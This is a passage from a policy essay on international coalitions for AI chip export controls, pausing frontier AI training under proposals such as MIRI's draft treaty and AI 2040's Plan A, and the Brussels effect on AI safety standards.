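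The dispute soon involved the rest of Europe. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and denied that European controls leaked. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside Emmanuel Macron, who spoke of European solidarity against economic pressure. These statements are collected in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but several of them come from Reuters. The Dutch parliament also wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

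### Can American law replace Dutch consent?

If American law can make ASML and Nikon refuse Chinese customers, the coalition no longer needs the Netherlands and Japan as members. The MATCH Act is based on the assumption that American law can do this.

Its legal basis is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which a product made abroad can need an American licence if it comes directly from American technology or software, or from a plant that relies on them. Baumgartner's text applies this idea broadly, covering foreign tools with any controlled American content and tools containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking machine probably contains such a chip.

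Washington's physical hold on ASML is narrower and comes from parts made in the United States. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's machines, and Washington can restrict what Cymer does with them. Baumgartner's text lists deep ultraviolet (DUV) light sources, lasers and optics among the parts to consider. But a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes rival light sources for DUV machines, so Washington might need Japan's help to stop ASML by withholding parts.

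Commercial pressure probably matters more than either. A toolmaker that defied Washington to sell to China would risk fines and the loss of American parts and customers. Under Baumgartner's text, the Commerce Department would write directly to the heads of companies in allied countries to set out their obligations and the penalties for not meeting them.

US restrictions on Huawei are a good precedent. In 2020 the United States used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders without Taiwan having to pass a law. The ban stopped Huawei from ordering under its own name, but in 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found TSMC silicon inside a Huawei AI processor. The silicon had apparently come through an intermediary, and a factory bound by the rule may still not know who its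 real customers are.

Washington also cannot make another government enforce the rule. Dutch customs officers and prosecutors answer to the Dutch government, and they see shipments and company records that American officials don't. Washington cannot stop the EU from forbidding European companies to comply, either. The EU has a blocking statute for that purpose, which it directed at American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and France's trade minister has said of the MATCH Act that all EU instruments remain available. But when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran even though the EU applied the statute, because they cared more about the American market. China is a far bigger customer than Iran was, so the result might be different, but ASML could hardly give up its American suppliers.

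The cost of coercion falls first on ASML. Chen cites the company's annual report, in which China accounted for 29.1% of sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and ASML expects around 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. That is close to everything ASML sold in China in 2025, so it looks like an upper limit. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that ASML would lose 10% of its expected revenue in 2028.

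Washington also loses cooperation that it may want later. The day before Sjoerdsma spoke in parliament, the Dutch foreign minister and Wang Yi issued a declaration in Beijing reaffirming the importance of consultations on export controls. An ally that discusses the controls with China is a worse partner in enforcing them. European governments and companies have a new reason to reduce the American content in their machines. That would take years, but it would weaken the leverage that the MATCH Act relies on.

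The United States can therefore use extraterritorial controls to ban new sales without Dutch and Japanese consent, probably for several years. These controls are a worse substitute for consent where denial depends on inspectors, company records or engineers visiting Chinese factories. The bill also seems to prefer consent, since it begins with diplomacy and lets the American controls lapse for any ally that adopts its own.

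### Smuggled and rented chips

A supplier that refuses to sell to China may still sell to a buyer who resells there. A typical smuggler sets up a company in a third country, buys servers there and ships them to China with false papers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would be a minor problem for the coalition. The median would be enough for a frontier project if one developer had all the chips in one place, but that is unlikely because smuggled chips tend to arrive in small batches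 for many buyers.

It makes more sense for a coalition to control chips at the point of sale, where there are few sellers, than to rely on transit states such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Chip Security Act takes this approach by tracking chips after they leave the United States. Smugglers change routes when one border tightens, so a coalition that relies on transit states needs all of them, including those that smugglers have not used yet. Individual transit states can still help, as Singapore did in February 2025 when it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia.

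Tracking reveals only that a chip has moved. To find the smuggler, the seller's home state needs help from police and customs in the transit state. If the transit state refuses, the United States can stop selling chips to it, which would hurt a country that wants its own data centres. Transit states are therefore useful members of the coalition, but one is necessary only if it is the main remaining smuggling route and the coalition is unwilling to stop selling to it.

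Renting is harder to stop with export rules, because a rented chip stays where it is. A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre and bring home only the finished model file. The AI Overwatch Act would cover this remote access, according to Faisal. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for US government audits.

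A host state has more power than a transit state, since it can inspect the building, demand the customer list or turn off the electricity. But data centres need a steady supply of new chips to stay competitive, which gives the United States leverage over their owners. This leverage is weakest for chips already installed. If a host state told its data centres to ignore American conditions, they could keep serving Chinese customers for years with the chips they already had. The coalition would therefore need a host with a very large stock as a member until those chips wore out.

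### When the target is not China

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader restriction, the AI diffusion rule, which exempted 18 allies and partners and limited chip sales to most other countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Most of the countries facing limits could not have made advanced chips even with free access to the tools, so they would have had to buy or rent them, and the United States could block both. For such countries, the Netherlands matters as a supplier of chipmaking tools only over a decade or so.

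If China is in the coalition, perhaps because the coalition wants to support a pause in frontier training by keeping chips from everyone else, China is a supplier rather than a target. The other members then have to consider whether it could undermine the restrictions. Today it probably couldn't do much, because Huawei still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia and Chinese developers want everything Huawei makes. As Chinese output grows, China could sell or rent more to outsiders. Once it could supply enough for a frontier project, the coalition needs China as a member to stop outsiders from either buying chips or renting compute, and China's exports need the same tracking as Nvidia's.

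A coalition can deny chips to outsiders for the long term only if those outsiders cannot put together a complete chip supply chain among themselves. A coalition of only the United States and China could not do this for long, because it would leave out Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which together have factories, memory and lithography machines. These states lack leading chip designers and some American tools and software, but that would only delay them.

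### Does denial speed up the target's own industry?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting its sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an inferior domestic machine, and without customers the domestic maker cannot improve. If the factory can't buy from ASML, it has to buy Chinese machines, which gives their maker money, feedback and a protected market. If those machines become good enough, lithography stops being a chokepoint and the coalition permanently loses its leverage over China.

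FDD Action forecasts the opposite. It argues that the DUV machines already in China need constant attention from their makers' engineers, so cutting off servicing could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. This forecast assumes the full cut-off in the bill as introduced, whereas the softened version leaves the decision to licensing officials in Washington. The forecast also assumes that Chinese engineers can't learn to maintain the machines themselves, which seems optimistic over more than a few years.

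China was already trying to build a complete chip industry before the 2022 controls, with a large state fund set up in 2014, so the controls strengthened an existing motive. After four years of controls, China still can't match Nvidia's output or ASML's best machines. Dassen could still be right, because chipmaking tools take a long time to develop and his warning is mainly about the 2030s. CXMT's recent gains show how fast a Chinese supplier can grow, although they are in ordinary memory, not HBM.

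Denial probably has both effects, reducing the number of chips China has now and increasing the number it can make later. A coalition that expects the decisive advances in AI within the next three to five years can reasonably accept that tradeoff. One that expects to need leverage over China in 2040 has much more reason to listen to ASML. Under either view, the worst policy is a partial restriction that scares Chinese chipmakers into buying domestic tools but leaves them enough foreign machines to keep producing in the meantime, which is roughly what the controls on DUV machines have done since 2023.

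## Pausing frontier training

China is the target of a coalition that denies it chips, but a coalition that wants to pause frontier training needs China as a member. A pause fails if even one capable developer keeps training, because those that stopped will only have handed it the lead.

Most supporters of a pause worry about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would do what people want, a problem researchers call alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. During a pause, people could keep using existing models, but developers would not train stronger ones.

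To pause frontier training, a coalition needs the home state of every developer that could reach the frontier during the pause. Once the leading developers stop, the frontier stays fixed and the developers behind it have time to catch up. Let T(s) be the number of months the best developer in state s would need to reach that frontier if it kept training. For a pause of L months, the coalition needs every state whose T(s) is less than L, so a longer pause requires more members.

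Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

| Length of the pause | States whose developers must stop |
|---|---|
| Up to about six months | United States |
| Six months to about two years | United States and China |
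| Longer | Also the home state of the next developer, then the one after that |

These figures are rough, since they rely on comparisons of each country's models in 2025. They also measure the time to reach the existing frontier, and superintelligence could be much further off. If one developer broke a pause in its seventh month, disaster would therefore not necessarily follow.

It is also unclear which country comes third. France and South Korea have their own developers, but none is close to the leaders. In Britain's case, an American law could stop Google DeepMind's training runs, but many of the company's researchers live in London and could start again under British law.

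### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. MIRI is an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

The draft limits training by counting FLOP, or floating-point operations. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The main limits are:

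- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, a million billion billion operations, the draft prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and have to let it monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train as they like.
- Developers may train an existing model further, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

The upper limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would pass it in about three hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, which it finished by early 2025, so the draft would forbid anyone to repeat that run. Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

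Outside monitored data centres, the draft allows clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, such a cluster would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs are slower. Anyone cheating would therefore have to link many small clusters, which is difficult and easier to notice than using one.

A limit on computing power is not enough by itself, because developers also improve models by finding better algorithms. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty impossible to verify. It still allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

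The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. Council decisions would need every member's agreement, and any member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the treaty but only a few to control its rules, so that the council can change them quickly. Other countries would have to accept rules written largely by the United States and China, which may be the part of the treaty they resist most.

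The aim is worldwide membership because a single superintelligence might be enough to make a pause worthless. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can tolerate more failure. It still limits the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside it or after leaving it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a better comparison is a wartime alliance, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, in which rivals work together because a common threat is worse. That comparison only helps if both governments already believe in the threat.

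In 2025 neither did, at least not strongly enough to stop, as Scher and colleagues admit. By September 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Discussing AI at a meeting is still far from agreeing on a treaty.

### Members and outsiders without chips

A pause that required every country to join would probably never start. In a follow-up post, MIRI argues that partial adoption can work if the coalition controls the supply of AI chips. Every potential developer would then be either in a member state, which could order it to stop, or in a state without enough computing power to reach the frontier.

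This makes T(s) depend on the coalition as well as on state s, because a developer takes longer to reach the frontier when fewer states will sell it chips or rent it data centres. A coalition can sustain a pause of L months if no outsider could reach the frontier in that time using the suppliers still open to it.

To control chips, a coalition also needs states that have no frontier developer. If Taiwan stayed out, TSMC could make chips for anyone who wanted to continue training, and if the Netherlands did, ASML could equip a new chipmaker. MIRI therefore names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players, alongside the United States and China.

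These states are necessary in somewhat different ways. If every other state joined, the United States could keep training alone, and so could China, because each has its own developers, data centres and chip factories. The Netherlands couldn't, since it has no leading developer and no factories for advanced processors or memory. Taiwan makes advanced processors but would soon run out of imported memory. These two threaten the pause mainly if other suppliers also stay out. The coalition needs enough chokepoint states to leave the outsiders without a complete supply chain, and more than one set of states would meet that requirement.

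South Korea comes closest to being a third necessary member, because it has developers as well as factories for both processors and memory. If the United States and China were members, South Korea would also be the only large source of HBM outside the coalition. If it joined too, other outsiders would find it very hard to build competitive AI chips, even with Taiwan's help. If it stayed out, its factories would slowly run down without foreign tools, but that might take longer than the pause.

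American law could replace some of these governments' consent for a few years, as it might in a coalition against China, but a pause meant to last decades can't rely on that.

Export controls don't remove chips that are already in data centres. Less than a fifth of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, but that is probably still more than a million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of those would be plenty for a frontier project if one developer could use them. MIRI concludes that countries with very large stocks of chips must join. American cloud companies own many of the chips outside the two countries, which reduces the problem, but a host government could still seize them.

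Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a non-member's stock would lose value over time. The draft also lets members act against a state that is heading for superintelligence, first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and then by seizing or disabling its hardware. That threat is hard to carry out against a nuclear power, which is another reason to have China and the United States as members. A member that leaves would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large clusters, but it is hard to see who would make China or the United States do so.

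A coalition can ban its members from training frontier AI on their own without pausing frontier training. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project to build AI that matches humans at all mental tasks. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. This membership suits a project meant to stay ahead of China, but it wouldn't suit a pause, because the members could stop only for as long as their lead lasted.

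### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

Scher and colleagues seem to assume that a follower that is a given number of months behind needs about that many months to catch up. Gan (2026) questions this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a mathematical model of two countries in which the follower is six months behind the leader.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. It helps a lot at first and then fades, because there is less and less left to learn from a leader that has stopped. If u is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops, and both the research speed and the rate of diffusion stay constant, then:

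catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With u = 4, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress and the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up. If the follower did all its own research, u would be close to zero, the ratio would be 1, and it would need only six months.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as an input to the model and worked backwards to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. The reasoning is still plausible for China, whose developers learn a great deal from American ones, and it suggests that an American pause might last somewhat longer than six months before China overtook the United States.

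The model also shows why longer pauses need more members. With both countries racing, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause cuts it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both countries do. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer than that, but a joint 24-month pause cuts the risk to 7%. These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79%, because the follower still has to go through the dangerous stage.

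Even after two countries agree to pause, the pause gets harder to keep over time if compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months while training is stopped, because companies still build data centres to serve their customers. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. This leaves the other country less time to find out and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

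Gan scores the outcomes for each country as 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, both countries race and it scores 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, because its expected score (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

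Inspectors find proof of cheating at random, at an average rate of m times a month. Over w months their chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring to reach the same chance. Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. This limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, so the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

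| Month of the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time is below 6.89 months. Enough monitoring to deter cheating would then cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. The game stops applying then because a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before the example's 36-month pause ends and everyone restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries can't sustain a pause even at the start.

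Small changes move the dates considerably. A country that needs two months to restart its training can count on cooperation only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes pausing more attractive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

**How much to trust it.** The dates are examples, not forecasts. Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring without evidence for their size, fixed the leader's own opportunity to cheat at 12 months, and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The game also treats losing the lead as decisive, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause would still reach the final level of AI first after restarting. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

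The threat to restart may be empty, too. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the simulation, a country that caught its rival breaking the pause would do better to keep waiting than to race. This problem should most worry people who think a race would be most dangerous. Gan finds that at an 80% risk, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasts until month 10.4.

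Regardless of those choices, the time to respond shrinks as long as compute keeps growing and the other inputs stay the same.

The gap shrinks faster between closely matched states. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two could not begin a pause at Gan's standard monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. Two countries with equally good models have no gap to close, so the result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but never starts if it takes six.

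Gan's model includes only two countries, but it gives a reason to bring near-frontier states in early and to keep their number small, because each additional one could cheat and would have little ground to make up. The model also suggests that a coalition can slow outsiders by keeping its methods secret, which chip controls don't do. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, whereas halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. The two measures may not be equally difficult, so this doesn't show that secrecy works better than chip controls, but a coalition that publishes its methods helps outsiders catch up sooner.

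### Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes pausing frontier training. It presents a scenario called Plan A, which recommends how governments should handle superintelligence and is written as a story about the years to 2040. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on 9 July 2026.

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They take joint control of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Developers continue to train models below a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Plan A is a managed slowdown that includes a pause of about five years, while Scher and colleagues would stop almost at once.

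The AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public, so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the frontier. It fears that whoever controlled the only superintelligence could take over the world, and it thinks open research would let outsiders spot unsafe work. In Gan's terms, this would deliberately create many near-equal rivals, which makes a secret advance faster and the pause harder to keep. Openness could also make monitoring easier, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

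Plan A handles the growth of compute better. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since it began. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that this is meant to return both sides to their position before the deal. If it worked, a party that cheated could not benefit from years of extra chips, and Gan's clock would run much more slowly. But each government would have to believe that its rival's new data centres would be destroyed, including any it had failed to find.

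Accounts of the membership differ. In the interview summary, the deal begins with the United States and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the other countries as something like observers that would follow the rules in return for data centres and a share of the wealth. He thinks they aren't strictly necessary, because only the United States and China can do much with AI, and the important chip companies are in those two countries or in states that depend on them.

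Alexander's view could be right for the first few years. But it assumes that Washington can direct TSMC and ASML without asking Taiwan and the Netherlands, and the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act shows how unwelcome that would be. For a deal that has to last from 2029 to 2040, it is safer to assume the broader membership described in the interview.

The rule for a pause also applies to hidden chips inside a member state. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander, and calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Such a project could stay hidden throughout the planned pause without defeating it, unless someone found a much more efficient training method.

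Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman puts individual authors' estimates at 3–15% and adds that they see about a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but the terms of a deal are still worth working out before anyone wants to sign it.

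Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it. In Kokotajlo's view, Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. This is the same diffusion that Gan describes, and it means Washington can begin before China has agreed to anything.

### Can companies stand in for states?

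Some of the developers' staff want governments to prepare for a slowdown. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that signatories by 28 July included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask for a pause. They turn to government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, would like developers to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

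In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies went further by making new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses as a proposed slowdown.

Companies that agreed on a limit would need a way to measure progress towards it, and a poor measure could let developers keep advancing while staying under the limit. If the companies measured how well a model predicts text, for example, developers could turn to reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at its tasks without making it better at predicting text.

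| Proposal | What it would stop | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | United States and China first, then nearly everyone |
| Plan A | Progress above a shared ceiling, then all progress for about five years | United States and China first, then states with major AI programmes or chip suppliers |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet, as it asks for tools to slow down later | US government, working with other countries |

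Companies can take the place of the United States at the start of a pause because they run the training, can stop it immediately, and know better than any official what a limit should cover. However, an agreement among companies needs more members than one among states. One American law could bind all five leading developers and any company founded later. Without a law, all five would have to join the agreement, and so would any newcomer that raised enough money and rented enough chips to train a frontier model.

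The companies also can't easily hold one another to a promise. They can't inspect a rival's data centre without its permission or cut off its chips, and agreeing to hold back products may break antitrust law unless the government allows it. Even if all five kept their word, the limit on an American pause would still apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that limit at six months, and Gan at perhaps a year.

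To go beyond that, they would need DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other leading Chinese developers. Those companies are unlikely to stop for long without Beijing's approval, and Beijing could order them to resume. Washington could do the same to American developers if it decided that a pause was bad for national security. A company's promise can therefore replace its home state's membership only while that state leaves the decision to the company.

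### Published models, better algorithms and researchers who move

Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, publish the models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A country that has never trained a strong model can begin with one of these and improve it. T(s) should therefore start from the best model a developer can get, not the best one it has built.

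This exposes a weak point in the draft treaty. Its limit on further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 73 days at full speed, or five months at half speed. The treaty doesn't require monitoring of a cluster that small, although it also limits the cluster's memory, which would make it awkward to train the largest models. A small improvement to a published model probably wouldn't reach the frontier. But a coalition can't recall released weights, so its members should stop publishing near-frontier models before the pause begins. The most important publishers are based in the United States and China, which the pause needs anyway.

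Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 next year, 1,200 in four years and 15 in eight. The draft would not monitor so few chips. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved about two years' worth of computing power.

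As the number of chips needed to reach the frozen frontier falls, more states can reach it and chip controls stop fewer of them. A pause depends on two governments at first, but gradually becomes like smallpox eradication, where any country could be the last holdout. This is the best argument for the draft treaty's research ban, and also the reason the ban has to cover so many people and places.

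People disagree about how quickly this would happen. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, progress would slow when the big training runs stopped, and eight years is too pessimistic. MIRI likewise expects a state with few chips to need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage.

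A third commenter asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm. Either could run a superintelligence in secret, without a data centre large enough for the other to find. Changing the coalition's members would not solve this problem. The deal would survive only if each government feared superintelligence so much that it would not run one even if the other did.

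Researchers who move abroad take knowledge with them that a follower would otherwise need time to acquire. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a few dozen arrivals could significantly help a small programme. Under the draft, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help with banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to work on safer projects, so that rogue states would have to offer more to hire them.

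These measures would discourage many people, but not all. A democracy can't easily stop its citizens from leaving or arrest them in a country that refuses to extradite them. Where they go matters more than how many leave. In a country with few chips, they could work on algorithms but could not train a frontier model. In a country with many chips but no strong developer, they could supply the missing expertise, and within months the pause might need the cooperation of a state it could previously do without.

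## Setting safety standards that firms abroad will follow

A pause requires the government of every capable developer to join, but a coalition can set safety standards by using its buying power. Such a coalition, called a standards club, sets rules for AI products and limits market access for firms that break them. The developers' home states don't have to join if the club's market is valuable enough that foreign firms would rather follow its rules than leave.

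### What a foreign firm will do

A foreign firm complies when the profit it would lose by leaving the club's market is greater than the cost of complying. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 worldwide, 40 of it in the club's market, and following the club's rules everywhere would cost 30. It would keep 60 by leaving and 70 by complying, so it complies, and customers everywhere get the safer product.

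Now suppose the developer could make a separate version that follows the rules, at a cost of 10, and sell it only in the club. It would keep 90, so it would leave its other products unchanged, and the club would protect only its own residents.

The developer generally chooses the smallest of three losses: the profit it earns in the club (m), the cost of complying everywhere (g) or the cost of a separate version (s). The club changes products worldwide only if g is the smallest.

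Large markets can substitute for one another, as with the six invented states. If g is 30 and a separate version is impossible, any group of states that brings the developer more than 30 is sufficient, and a state is necessary only if it accounts for at least 70 of the developer's 100. Few states matter that much to a global company, except perhaps its home market.

States can combine the leverage of their markets only if their rules match. Suppose three states, each worth 15 to a developer, set different rules that each cost 20 to follow. The developer would leave all three, because complying in each would cost more than the market is worth. If the states agreed on one rule that cost 20 in total, the developer would comply, because leaving would cost it 45.

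### Rules that a firm can confine to one market

A firm can easily limit its compliance with a rule to one market if it can comply by changing the product at a late stage. For example, a developer can use an output filter, which is software that checks a model's answers and blocks some of them, and turn it on only for users in one country.

Other rules affect the product much earlier, so the developer has to change something fundamental and then maintain two versions side by side. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this early forking.

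| Rule | Can a firm apply it in one market only? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Software can add them by country |
| Filters on a model's answers | Yes | The filter is separate from the model |
| Limits on training data or methods | Rarely | A second model needs a second training run |
| Security against theft of the model | No | The same model serves every market |
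| Testing and managing the model's risks | Mostly no | The same tests and staff cover every market |

Companies don't always sell different versions of a product in different markets, even when doing so is cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung think companies might keep labels on AI-generated content outside Europe because customers could see removing them as dishonest.

A developer can also avoid a training rule by selling only an older model in the club. If the older model still earns 25 of the original 40, withholding the new one costs the developer 15, which is less than the 30 that compliance would cost. The club can therefore lose access to the best models even if every company keeps selling there.

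If a firm follows a safety standard only in Europe, how well the standard protects Europeans depends on the harm. Europeans will still see a label saying that a video is fake, but a filter on the European version of a model won't protect them from a pathogen that someone designs elsewhere with the unfiltered version.

### The Brussels effect

In a 2012 paper, the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence on companies and laws in other countries. The best-known case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep access to the European market, and that the law influenced company policies and government rules in at least 120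 countries.

Siegmann and Anderljung restate and extend Bradford's conditions for companies to apply a region's rules elsewhere:

- The region has a large market, and multinational companies serve it.
- Its rules are stricter than those of other countries in at least some respects.
- Its regulators can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
- Customers inside and outside the region keep buying even if the rules make products dearer or somewhat worse.
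- Maintaining separate versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung call the effect de facto when companies voluntarily follow European rules abroad, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows European rules has a reason to lobby its own government to impose them on its local rivals. China has used European laws on chemicals, hazardous substances and personal data as models for its own.

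China's market is less useful for spreading standards than its size suggests. Companies often already make separate products for China, so a Chinese rule gives them little reason to change what they sell elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's AI Act to have its strongest influence through its rules for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They cited an estimate that these systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The EU has since postponed the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so that prediction is still untested. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are already in force.

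### The AI Act's first test

All developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Most of the duties concern how a developer works, so a developer would gain little by making a separate European version of its model.

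The Commission can demand information, test a model, order changes to it or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

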